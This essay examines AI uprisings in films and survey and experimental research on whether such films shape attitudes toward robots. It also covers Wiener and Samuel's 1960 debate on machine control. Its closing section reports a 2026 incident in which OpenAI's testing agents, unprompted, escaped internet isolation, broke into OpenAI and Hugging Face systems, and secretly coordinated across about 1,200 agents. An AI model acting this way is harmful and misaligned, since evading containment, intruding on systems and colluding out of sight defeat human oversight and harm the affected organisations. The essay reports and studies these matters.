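The first two *Terminator* films give different accounts of why Skynet, a military computer, attacks people. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says that the new defence network "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a robot from the future gives more detail. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and begins to learn "at a geometric rate". On 29 August it becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

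The second account adds learning and gives Skynet a much more understandable motive, because the humans move against it first. Short retellings tend to omit the humans' action. *The Terminator*, a review in the American magazine *Reason*, says that Skynet achieves sentience, perceives humanity as a threat and attacks. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, mentions nothing between self-awareness and the nuclear attack. Both are fair summaries of the 1984 film, where nobody tries to switch Skynet off. But a person who knows only the short version could easily conclude that a machine attacks because it has become aware.

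*Terminator 2* also has a learning machine on the human side. Its hero is a robot of the same model as the killer in the first film, but the human resistance has captured it and sent it back in time to protect a boy, John Connor. It tells him that it has a "learning computer" and learns more as it spends more time with people. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, Curtin points out that it learns not to kill and learns something about human emotion. In a scene from the longer version of the film, the robot explains that Skynet sets its robots' chips to read-only before sending them out alone, and John and his mother reset the switch. Skynet freezes its robots' values to stop their behaviour drifting, as a cautious manufacturer might. Curtin thinks that most viewers have remembered the apocalypse better than the robot that learned to be good, but gives no data to support this.

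### Waking up and wanting out

In *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites a young programmer called Caleb to test whether a robot named Ava has a mind. Nathan keeps her locked up, and Caleb decides to help her escape. She gets out, Nathan dies, and she leaves Caleb trapped in the building.

Scholars interpret the ending of Ex Machina differently. Goode reads it as a story of self-empowerment, in which a female robot frees herself from both the man who made her and the man who wants to rescue her. Baker sees a warning about machines that can think and manipulate people. A third reading depends less on whether Ava is conscious. Nathan tells Caleb that the real test was whether she could use him to escape, which would take imagination, empathy and manipulation. If Nathan gave her that goal, she did what he built her to do, and he failed to lock the doors well enough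 to stop her. Alex Garland, the writer and director, never establishes how much she feels.

The television series *Westworld* (2016–2022) takes place in a theme park where visitors can act out violent fantasies on humanlike robots, called hosts, whose memories the staff erase afterwards. Robert Ford, one of the park's founders, adds an update that lets the hosts draw on their old memories. A host called Dolores begins to recall what visitors have done to her, and at the end of the first season she shoots Ford and then fires on his guests.

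The robot hosts in the series Westworld have grievances against humans, but their rebellion was also planned by Ford, the park's co-founder. A host called Maeve plots to leave the park and recruits other hosts to help her, then discovers that someone wrote the escape plan into her code. She boards the train out but gets off to look for her daughter. Many viewers take this to be her first free choice, since the plan in her code had her leaving. The rebellion is therefore partly programmed by a person, and it is hard to tell which of the hosts' actions are their own.

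The cause is even less certain in *The Matrix* (1999). Baker writes that the machines became self-aware and rebelled against their creators. But in the film, the rebel leader Morpheus says that people created artificial intelligence and a war followed, but that nobody knows which side struck first.

### Faults and malicious owners

The original *Westworld* (1973), which Michael Crichton wrote and directed, has the same kind of park but no talk of memory or suffering. The robots begin to fail in small ways. A mechanical rattlesnake bites a guest, and a robot servant refuses a guest's advances. A staff member points out that the faults are spreading from one part of the park to another like an infectious disease. He adds that computers designed some of the robots, so the staff don't know exactly how they work. Then a robot gunfighter, which is supposed to lose every duel, shoots a guest dead.

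Crichton never identifies the fault in Westworld's robots. They might have something like a virus, or they might be tired of losing. The film comes closest to learned behaviour in a remark about computers designing robots, but the remark is mainly about people being unable to repair machines they don't understand.

Two films from 2025 make humans responsible for the robots' violence. In *Companion*, a man alters the settings of his robot girlfriend, Iris, so that she can kill a rich acquaintance he wants to rob. She kills the acquaintance while defending herself from him, as her owner intended. She later gets hold of the phone that controls her and uses it to raise her own intelligence. In *M3GAN 2.0*, a military robot called AMELIA seems to have escaped human control, but a campaigner against AI has been directing her. His plan depends on the public readily believing that a machine has rebelled.

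### When going beyond the program helps

In some equally popular films, robots save people by going beyond their programming. Robby the Robot, in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), was an early benign robot, and many others have followed.

The computer in *WarGames* (1983) controls American nuclear missiles and plays war games to practise. A teenager breaks into it by telephone, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer goes on playing after he hangs up and tries to obtain the real launch codes, because it does not distinguish the game from a war. To stop it, the boy has it play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game ends in a draw. It then runs through its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them and gives up.

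The computer in *WarGames* causes the danger by pursuing the objective it was built to pursue, which is winning. The danger ends when it learns, by playing against itself, that nobody can win some games. Samuel's checkers program also practised against itself, but it learned how to win.

In *Short Circuit* (1986), lightning strikes a military robot called Number 5, which then wanders away from the factory. A woman takes it in, and it learns from her encyclopedia and television. When it crushes a grasshopper, it asks her to reassemble the insect. She explains that she can't, and Number 5 realises that its makers' plan to disassemble it would kill it too. After that, it refuses to be a weapon. In *Westworld* (1973), by contrast, malfunctioning robots massacre the guests.

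WALL-E, in the 2008 film of that name, has spent 700 years alone compacting rubbish on an abandoned Earth. Nobody designed him to collect lighters and watch an old musical, but he does both. The people who left live aboard a spaceship, where they have grown too idle to walk. When WALL-E and another robot bring them a living plant, proof that they can go home, the ship's autopilot tries to get rid of it. The autopilot does harm by obeying an outdated secret order, given centuries earlier when the authorities had decided that Earth was beyond saving. The captain has to switch the autopilot off by hand. WALL-E, by contrast, is useful largely because of how he has changed since he was built.

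*The Wild Robot* (2024) goes further in making learning a virtue. Roz, a household robot, washes up on an island with no people to serve. She sits still and listens until she understands the animals, whom she tells, "Sometimes, to survive, we must become more than we were programmed to be." After accidentally crushing the rest of a gosling's family, she raises it as its mother. Her full name, ROZZUM unit 7134, recalls Čapek's factory, but she doesn't share Radius's wish to be master.

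*TRON: Ares* (2025) includes both a program that learns to disobey and one that kills because it takes an order literally. Ares, the hero, is a security program that his owner can bring into the physical world as a soldier. He studies a woman he has orders to capture, becomes curious about her life and decides to protect her instead. His deputy, Athena, receives an order to complete the mission by any means necessary, and she kills her owner's mother for getting in the way.

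In *Her* (2013), Samantha, an operating system, goes beyond her programming without rescuing or attacking anyone. She has a love affair with her lonely user, develops far beyond him and finally breaks his heart by leaving with other systems like her.

### What scholars found across many films

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found the four hopes and four matching fears that also appear in the British survey of attitudes to AI. They paired the fear of an uprising with the hope of dominance, which is the hope that AI might give its owners power over others. A machine strong enough to defeat its owner's enemies could also defeat its owner if the owner lost control of it, which is more or less what happens with Skynet and Colossus. According to Baker, Cave and Dihal's collection included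 the 35 highest-grossing robot films, and they were describing the English-speaking West.

Paula Murphy, who teaches film at Dublin City University, studied more than 50 films from the 1950s to 2020 for her book *AI in the Movies* (2024). In an interview of the same name (Gregory, 2024), she said that film AIs are usually self-aware and emotionally complex, that most films present AI as something to fear, and that human resistance usually defeats the threat, at least for a while. She also thinks that AI characters often reflect unpleasant human traits such as ambition, jealousy and revenge. This would explain why so many fictional machines want power.

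Murphy's finding that most of the machines are self-aware depends partly on how she chose her films. She included only strong AI, meaning machines that are independent individuals with their own desires and moral code, and excluded *RoboCop* because its hero is a cyborg. Her other findings don't have this problem, because a machine with a mind could just as easily be friendly.

Murphy and Goode both connect the films to their times. Murphy sees many similarities between AI films of the 1950s to 1970s and the monster films of that era, which presented the creature as an aberration. She also noticed a few films from the decade or so before the interview about using AI to extend human life, such as *Transcendence* (2014), though she thought it might be too early to call this a trend. Goode links *R.U.R.* to the industrial conflicts of its day, *The Terminator* to home computers and the late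 Cold War, and *The Matrix* to the spread of the internet.

Fear of nuclear war plausibly influenced these films, but it explains their setting better than the cause of the rebellion. *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) both put a computer in charge of American nuclear missiles. In *The Terminator*, the computer becomes intelligent and starts a war, while in *WarGames* it learns that nuclear war can't be won and calls one off. Fear of nuclear war can account for the missiles in both films, but not for the computers' opposite decisions.

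Written science fiction has followed a similar course. Walton (2024), in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, looked mainly at short stories from the previous decade and found that most of them ignored machine learning. They were still about older questions, such as whether a machine can feel and whether it will rise up, either by breaking its rules or by applying them too literally. Even Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018) is mostly about robots who build a lift into space and then revolt. Its narrator objects to the title phrase, saying, "I just call it learning." Walton compares this to a person rejecting a slur, so Howey uses the term to make a point about prejudice, and the story has little to do with how machines learn.

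### Learning, consciousness and hostility

Goode identifies a plot shared by *2001*, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and similar stories. A machine becomes conscious and, in rebelling against its creators, goes beyond its programming to become something they never intended. Exceeding the program, becoming conscious and turning hostile are practically one event in this plot. *Terminator 2* adds learning at the start and covers the whole sequence in a few lines of dialogue.

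Other films show that these things can happen separately:

| Machine | Learns? | Conscious? | Harms people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, *Terminator 2* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colossus | Yes | Left open | Yes |
| Robots in *Westworld* (1973) | No sign of it | Left open | Yes |
| Autopilot in *WALL-E* | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes |
| Computer in *WarGames* | Yes | Left open | Nearly, until it learns to stop |
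| Samantha, *Her* | Yes | Yes | Only emotionally |
| Number 5, *Short Circuit* | Yes | Yes | No |

The table shows that screenwriters can make a machine dangerous without having it learn, and can let one learn and become self-aware without making it dangerous. It is only a selection, so it can't show how common each combination is. Skynet and Number 5 differ mostly in what they want once they become self-aware. Both learn quickly and find out that people intend to switch them off or take them apart, but Skynet starts a nuclear war while Number 5 runs away.

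Films separate learning from hostility more often than they separate it from consciousness. Number 5 and Roz are friendly, but like Skynet they learn from experience and end up with feelings. The wall robot that learned to stand still had no mind and no hostility toward anyone, but it failed to do what its designer wanted. The closest film examples are Colossus and the computer in *WarGames*, although both talk, which makes them easy to mistake for people.

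## Whether watching the films changes attitudes toward robots

In several surveys, the people who have seen or can remember the most robot films are the least negative about robots, and the few experiments have mostly found that films have little or no effect on attitudes. Still, people who are afraid of robots often mention films when explaining why, and people who think the fear is foolish often blame films for it. Some researchers also take the influence for granted. *Robocalypse?*, an article about attitudes toward autonomous robots, opens by claiming that films such as *The Terminator* contribute to mixed feelings about these robots by showing them as highly capable but also unpredictable and out to destroy humanity.

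### The claim that films distort policy

The strongest version of the claim concerns law as well as feelings. For decades, films and television series have shown machines that disobey, rebel, malfunction or evolve until they kill people. Some legal critics of AI regulation argue that these stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively, and that this matters now that governments are considering pausing AI development or creating an agency to license advanced systems. A pause could be hard to end because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and licensing could hold back innovation. The critics think governments should allow for the distorting influence of science fiction before deciding on such measures.

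*Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, similarly argues that dystopian stories about AI and robots make heavy-handed regulation more likely and distract from more immediate problems. It quotes John Jordan, a business professor at Penn State, who wrote of robots that "no technology has ever been so widely described and explored before its commercial introduction".

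The argument works only if films increase fear in enough people to affect public opinion. The added fear must then change what people want from governments, but in the experiments on Corion, the imaginary office assistant, descriptions that made AI seem more harmful did not detectably increase support for bans. The fear must also be mistaken, since a film can alert people to a real danger. Most of the research concerns only whether films make people more afraid.

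### How a film could change someone's mind

Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in the 1970s, holds that long exposure to repeated media portrayals shapes what people believe about the real world. Someone who watches crime dramas every night, for example, may come to overestimate their chance of being robbed. Gerbner and Gross studied television as a whole, but later researchers applied the idea to particular genres, including science fiction. If the theory applies to robots, attitudes toward them should change slowly over years of viewing, and no single film should have much effect.

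A single film could affect attitudes more if it works by absorbing the viewer. Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation and measure it with questions such as whether people could picture themselves in the scene. People caught up in a story may argue with it less. Few people watching Skynet launch its missiles, for example, ask how a defence computer would develop desires.

Films could also supply examples that come easily to mind. People often judge how likely something is by how readily they can think of a case, which is called the availability heuristic. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, argues that experts and ordinary citizens both turn to fiction for such examples when a problem is new, especially when they fear the end of the world, for which history offers few examples. He adds that people do not seem to process fiction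 and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways. This may go too far, because *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which people used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story was fantastical than when it had an ordinary setting.

The films could also improve attitudes toward robots. According to contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport developed to explain prejudice, people come to think better of another group as they meet more of its members, and meeting them on screen might help too. Even a frightening film can make a technology look exciting. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror story about virtual reality, generated enthusiasm for developing it.

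### People who have seen more robot films

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a short version of the NARS (higher scores are more negative). They recruited 132 of them in London at Secret Cinema, where the audience dresses up and explores a warehouse full of actors and sets before watching an undisclosed film, in this case *Blade Runner*. The other 155 answered online.

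People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes toward robots (r = −0.281). The number of films seen was associated with about 8% of the variation in attitudes. If robot films mainly spread fear, one would expect people who had seen more of them to have more negative attitudes.

People choose what they watch, so the films may not be the reason that people who watch more of them like robots more. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that science fiction fans are probably interested in technology to begin with. This difference could even hide a harmful effect. Suppose that higher scores mean worse attitudes and that each robot film raises a viewer's score by 0.05 points. Technology enthusiasts would have scored 2.0 without any films, but they watch eight and score 2.4. Other people would have scored 2.8, but they watch four and score 3.0. In a survey, the people who watched more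 films would have better attitudes, even though every film had made attitudes worse.

The researchers also tested each film separately. People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E*, which all have sympathetic robots, had slightly less negative attitudes toward robots (effects equivalent to correlations of 0.12 or 0.13). None of the films the researchers had classed as negative, such as *The Terminator* or *2001*, was significantly associated with attitudes.

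These separate results are less reliable than the overall correlation. Testing 12 films gives a good chance of finding at least one apparent effect by luck, so researchers usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Riek and colleagues state that they did so, but the test statistics they report correspond to uncorrected probabilities of about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Multiplying these by 12, as the correction they name requires, would leave none of the three films significant. But 12 independent tests would produce three or more such results by luck only about 2% of the time, so the sympathetic films may be related to attitudes, though it is unclear which ones are.

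Finding no effect for hostile robots is also not strong evidence that such portrayals don't harm attitudes. The researchers classified the films crudely. *I, Robot* counted as negative although one of its robots, Sonny, helps the human hero stop the uprising. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* also counted as negative, although its main character is a robot boy who wants his mother to love him. *WALL-E* counted as positive despite its hostile autopilot. The researchers also did not ask how recently or how often people had seen a film, or whether they had watched it to the end.

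### The robots that people remember

S. Shyam Sundar and other researchers at Penn State studied older adults, who may one day have robots as carers. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, they asked 379 people aged 60 to 86 to list up to three films they remembered watching that featured a robot. Of these people, 160 named one film, 129 named two and 90 named three. Those who named more films were less anxious about robots, and this seemed to hold even when the robots they remembered were threatening. T. Franklin Waddell, one of the researchers, called this one of the most surprising results.

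Participants who felt more sympathy for the robots they had named were also more positive about robots in general. Sundar concluded that sympathetic and humanlike portrayals reduce anxiety, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that. People who already like robots may find WALL-E more touching and remember him better.

The number of films people recall is also a poor measure of how many they have seen. Someone who has seen twenty robot films but is bored by the questionnaire may list one, while someone with a good memory who has seen only three may list them all. At that age, people with sharper memories might also be more confident about new technology, and this alone could produce the result. Everyone in the sample named at least one film, so the survey has no comparison group of people who remember no film robots.

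By contrast, a German survey found that people who knew more fictional robots that people perceive negatively were more likely to expect robots to become a threat to humans. For *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) interviewed 13 students about social robots, which interact with people by following human social norms, and then surveyed 433 people online. Respondents with more experience of robots in the media also tended to have higher expectations of what robots can do, and those with higher expectations were more likely to expect social robots to become part of everyday life.

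This conflicts with the other two surveys less than it seems to. Horstmann and Krämer asked whether robots might threaten humanity in the long run, while the NARS includes questions about how people would feel when dealing with a robot. A person can be relaxed about having a robot in the kitchen and still think that robots might eventually threaten humanity. Horstmann and Krämer also looked at negative characters separately, whereas the overall correlation in the Secret Cinema survey came from counting all the films together. But their survey has the same weakness as the others, because people who fear robots may take more notice of the villains.

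### Science fiction and technologies nobody has built

Surveys about other technologies help to show whether science fiction makes people wary of technology in general. In several, people who watch more science fiction were more favourable toward gene editing, therapeutic cloning and AI. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 US adults about two technologies that do not exist, mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable). Quotas made the sample roughly match the population in age, gender, race, education, income and region.

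Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction, from less than a few times a month (0) to nearly every day (3). Those who watched at least a few times a month also rated how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt, again from 0 to 3. Everyone reported how closely they followed news about science and technology. The researchers then estimated how much attitudes differed with each step up these scales, after allowing for age, politics, religion, overall viewing and other differences between people:

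| Attitude | Science fiction viewing | Immersion | Science news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading (0–4) | 0.31 | Not significant | 0.42 |
| Support for terraforming (0–4) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Belief that people will develop mind uploading (0–3) | Not significant | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Belief that people will develop terraforming (0–3) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The viewing column gives the total relationship, including any part that runs through immersion. On average, someone who watched science fiction nearly every day would support mind uploading about 0.9 points more (3 × 0.31) than someone who hardly watched any, a fairly large gap on a five-step scale. The gap is striking because stories about mind uploading are often grim. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, for example, a man imprisons uploaded minds as servants.

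The results fit the idea that stories make a technology seem possible and interesting even when they end badly, but also the idea that people who like futuristic technology watch more science fiction. The researchers could not rule out the second explanation, though they noted that few people are likely to have views on terraforming strong enough to affect their viewing. That seems right, but a general enthusiasm for technology could easily affect both what people watch and what they think of terraforming.

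The immersion figures need more caution because people who watched science fiction less than a few times a month automatically scored 0, the same as regular viewers who never felt immersed. The score therefore partly measures how often people watched, which makes it difficult to tell how much immersion itself mattered. Following science news was more strongly related to all four attitudes than watching science fiction was, so science fiction was probably not the main influence.

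These results can't be applied directly to robots, because a terraformed planet cannot turn on the people who made it, and most people have heard many more stories about robots than about terraforming.

### Showing people a film

Appel and colleagues avoided self-selection by randomly assigning students to watch either *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about a man who claims to be building a time machine. Both are science fiction films just under an hour and a half long, and viewers found them equally absorbing, but only *Robot and Frank* has a robot in it. After excluding people who had missed the follow-up or already knew one of the films, the researchers analysed answers from 56 students, 41 of them women.

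Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* were clearer about what a care robot is and could do, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was still 0.97 points in an online survey about two weeks later. But their willingness to use such a robot themselves or for their relatives was only 0.16 points higher immediately after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, differences that could easily have arisen by chance.

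Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that such robots fitted their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Using mediation analysis, as the 2017 study of autonomous robots did to connect threat with dislike, the researchers estimated that this route raised willingness by 0.30 points. The overall difference was only 0.16, so other routes in the same analysis must have lowered willingness. The researchers suggest that understanding a robot better can also put people off. The analysis has the same weakness as in the 2017 study, because the researchers randomly assigned the film but not how clear an idea students had of care robots or how well they felt the robots fitted their principles.

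The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a real effect on willingness. The margin of error around the difference of 0.16 runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the true effect could be slightly harmful or fairly beneficial. The robot in the film was kind to Frank. Appel and colleagues say that a story in which human arrogance creates a dangerous technology might have produced more negative results.

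Stein and Banks (2023), in *Valenced media effects on robot-related attitudes and mental models*, came closer to testing this by comparing positive with negative portrayals of robots. They treated the portrayals as parasocial contact, meaning contact with a group through its characters in the media. Many of participants' beliefs and attitudes stayed the same whichever portrayal they saw, but the portrayals slightly changed how participants understood robots and how much social distance they wanted to keep from humanoid ones.

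Other experiments have used much shorter material. In one that Appel and colleagues describe, people who read a brief story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read an information leaflet about it. In another, participants saw pictures and videos of humanlike service robots making social gestures and read a short story about a person and a robot. Their NARS scores fell compared with those of a group that saw nothing (d = 0.37). This change may not be due to the story alone, and after seeing a series of pleasant robots, participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

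A direct test of the common claim that films change attitudes toward robots would randomly assign people to watch either a robot-uprising film or an equally tense thriller without robots, then ask about their attitudes several weeks later. Researchers would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. With 56 people, they would have the same chance only if the effect were about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is more than anyone should expect from a single film. Such experiments seem to be rare, perhaps because showing a whole film to hundreds of people is expensive.

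### Killer robots and devoted fans

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction has this effect and described the results on Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included some with killer robots.

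Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them. The researchers also asked half the sample about the films before asking about weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, but this made no significant difference overall. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The effect appeared only among the most devoted fans.

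Science fiction fans' greater opposition could be due to other differences between fans and non-fans, since nobody assigned them to watch the films. But the researchers randomized the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among fans who had just thought about films is better evidence that fiction influenced their answers. This result fits the availability heuristic, because a reminder can only bring to mind what someone already remembers. However, it comes from a small part of the sample, and chance findings are more common in small groups.

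These fans were more negative than other people, but in the Secret Cinema survey, the people who had seen the most robot films were less negative. Both results could be correct, because the questions were about different machines, and a person who would love to own a household robot may strongly object to armed ones.

Carpenter and Young conclude that Americans dislike autonomous weapons mainly because of legitimate worries about them. When asked to explain their views in their own words, few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections. This reading is reasonable and counts against the idea that campaigners created the opposition with a frightening name. It is weaker evidence against cultivation theory, because the experiment varied a label and the order of some questions, while cultivation is supposed to take years. If thirty years of *Terminator* films had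 made nearly everyone uneasy about armed robots, one more reminder might not add anything.

### The same robots as fact and as fiction

*Attitudes toward robots*, Naneva's (2021) doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, describes an experiment in which everyone saw the same robots, but some participants believed the robots were real and others believed they were fictional. Those who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes, both toward those robots and toward robots in general. The groups' implicit attitudes, which psychologists measure indirectly instead of asking for an opinion, did not differ.

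In a second experiment, Naneva showed people pictures of either fictional or real robots. People again viewed the real robots more favourably, but this time the difference appeared in their implicit attitudes and not in the attitudes they reported. This reversal makes the findings harder to interpret. Neither experiment shows whether fiction lowered people's opinion of robots or reality raised it, and only the first would support the complaint about films. However, the robots in the first experiment were identical, so their looks cannot explain why people preferred the ones they believed to be real.

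### Takeover fears in a discussion about care

Surveys record opinions given in a few seconds, but in December 2018 the British government's business department commissioned longer discussions about robots in health and social care. *BEIS Public Attitudes to Science* (Ogunshakin, Roberts and Busby, 2019) reports what the 62 participants said. Half spent a week in an online discussion with reading material, tasks and experts to consult. The other half, who lacked internet access or were not confident online, attended 90-minute focus groups in Nottingham and Belfast.

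Participants had learned about robots mainly from popular culture and personal experience, and they mentioned *Doctor Who* in particular. Some feared that robots would take over, a fear the researchers traced to films and television of the 1980s and 1990s. One woman wondered whether she had seen "too many science fiction films where robots take over the world". But participants also remembered a harmless robot from the same period, Number 5 from *Short Circuit*, from their childhood.

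Fear of a takeover was often about robots learning. Participants in the online discussion worried, without prompting, that robots would learn more than humans and become a threat. A man in one focus group asked when a robot learns to make its own decisions. Older people tended to be more worried than younger ones about robots learning more, while people in the online discussion were generally more excited about it. Some of those with little or no internet access said there was nothing to fear, because people make robots and a robot can only be as harmful as its developers allow. Turkle heard the same reassurance from adults in the early 1980s.

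During the discussions, participants began to question the story about robots taking over, and some turned to how people use robots now. Participants with personal experience of robots tended to be more comfortable with them and less concerned about a takeover. Throughout, participants worried that robots would take people's jobs and could not replace human warmth in caring for vulnerable people. They also remained less willing to accept fully autonomous robots in care because they did not trust the robots to work without human oversight.

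If films were the main source of people's unease, more of it would probably have disappeared once they stopped talking about films, but they still had fairly practical objections to particular robots. However, 62 people cannot represent the country, and the organisers had given the online participants information about useful robots, which may have changed what they talked about as much as what they thought. It is also unclear how long the change lasted, and the woman who had seen too many films might have gone back to her earlier feelings when she next saw one on television.

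### Changing an attitude or supplying the words

Her remark doesn't show whether the films made her afraid of robots. She might already have been uneasy about the speed of change or about being left behind, which she mentioned in the same answer, and have used the films to describe a feeling that was hard to put into words. If films create the fear, people who have never seen them should be less afraid, but if films only supply the words, those people should be just as afraid and describe it differently.

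Asking people whether films influenced them does not establish whether they did. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents said that science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly, and only 16 said it had influenced them extremely. The researchers recruited through online forums for science fiction and AI and then through their own contacts, which probably explains why about a third of the respondents had doctorates and many were keen on the genre. More importantly, people seldom know where their opinions came from. Someone may assume that the Terminator shaped her views simply because it is the first thing she thinks of.

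Even if science fiction did influence people's views, it may not have made them afraid. Of the same 121 people, 59% expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives and 27% expected a negative one. A common theme in their comments on science fiction was that it helps people imagine and develop future technology.

The evidence that films supply people's images of robots is much better than the evidence that they change attitudes. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. She told Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. She said that real AI systems have no malevolence, but that people asked to imagine a powerful one tend to think of a scheming machine. Campaigners like Javorsky and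 critics of regulation both complain about this image. The critics think it makes people worry too much about AI, while Javorsky thinks it makes them worry about the wrong thing.

This matters for the legal argument because people who see a Terminator above a newspaper article about autonomous weapons may object to the weapons for reasons unrelated to the picture. Most of the Americans who told Carpenter and Young why they objected to such weapons didn't mention science fiction. Someone who had never heard of Skynet could still dislike the idea of a machine that decides whom to kill, and might compare it to a landmine.

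## How the films compare with machines that actually learn

### Wiener's warning

Eight years before HAL appeared in cinemas, two scientists argued in the journal *Science* about whether a learning machine could escape its makers' control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) began by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. People who believed this tended to assume that they could correct a machine whenever they liked.

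Wiener pointed to checkers programs like Samuel's, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. People who had played against these programs called their play original. Wiener thought the makers of such programs had already lost fully effective control of them.

A machine can be dangerous in this way just by being faster than people, even if it is no cleverer. Wiener accepted that engineers could perhaps understand everything a machine did, given enough time, but thought they might still be working it out long after the machine had finished. He compared their situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't help someone who finds out too late that she should press it.

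Speed matters most when the machine has the wrong aim. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs' story about a charm that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

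His most alarming example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and still destroy the country. *WarGames* used much the same idea 23 years later, although its computer learns to stop playing.

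Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) treats the essay as the beginning of a new way of thinking about people and machines, and places *2001* and *Colossus* among the films that expressed the fears of the period. Those fears also had a more ordinary source in the spread of computers through industry. By Hong's count, US manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

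### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied to Wiener in September 1960. In the excerpts at Today in Science History, he argues that any "intentions" a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from the programmer's by following the programmer's rules. He says that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine produces only what people have put into it. Anyone who disagrees, he wrote, must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion. Wiener had mentioned the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, and Samuel responded that a machine is not a genie.

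Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains won't take over the world. Samuel had a reason to be reassuring because he worked for IBM, which sold computers, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Samuel was right that his checkers program had no will, but Wiener had not said that it did. Wiener's main argument, illustrated by the bottle factory, depends only on people choosing a purpose badly and a machine pursuing it too fast for them to stop. He did invite the misunderstanding by comparing machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient. He thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible, which a reader could easily take to mean that a clever machine will long for freedom.

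Both men therefore thought that a machine's purpose comes from people, but only Samuel inferred that people remain in charge of it. Wiener saw the danger in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions" in his reply. The robot that parked itself in the middle of the floor derived its behaviour from its designer's reward, using a rule she wrote, and still did something she didn't want. Samuel knew about this problem, since he had built a safeguard against it into his own program.

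Two decades later, Samuel (1981) drafted comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener and showed how close their views had once been. Wiener had written there that the dangers of the machine were "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and did not come from an independent will. Samuel thought this was still valid. But he called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained that people who shared them were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

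The two agreed that people would be at fault, since a badly chosen purpose is also a human failing, but they disagreed about how much harm a human mistake could do once a machine had learned and could act faster than its makers. In 1960 there was hardly any evidence to help settle that question.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and use security flaws in software. The models had no bodies and worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by giving commands to a computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, without any human telling them to, the agents got round the controls that should have isolated them from the internet and then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people.

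An outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

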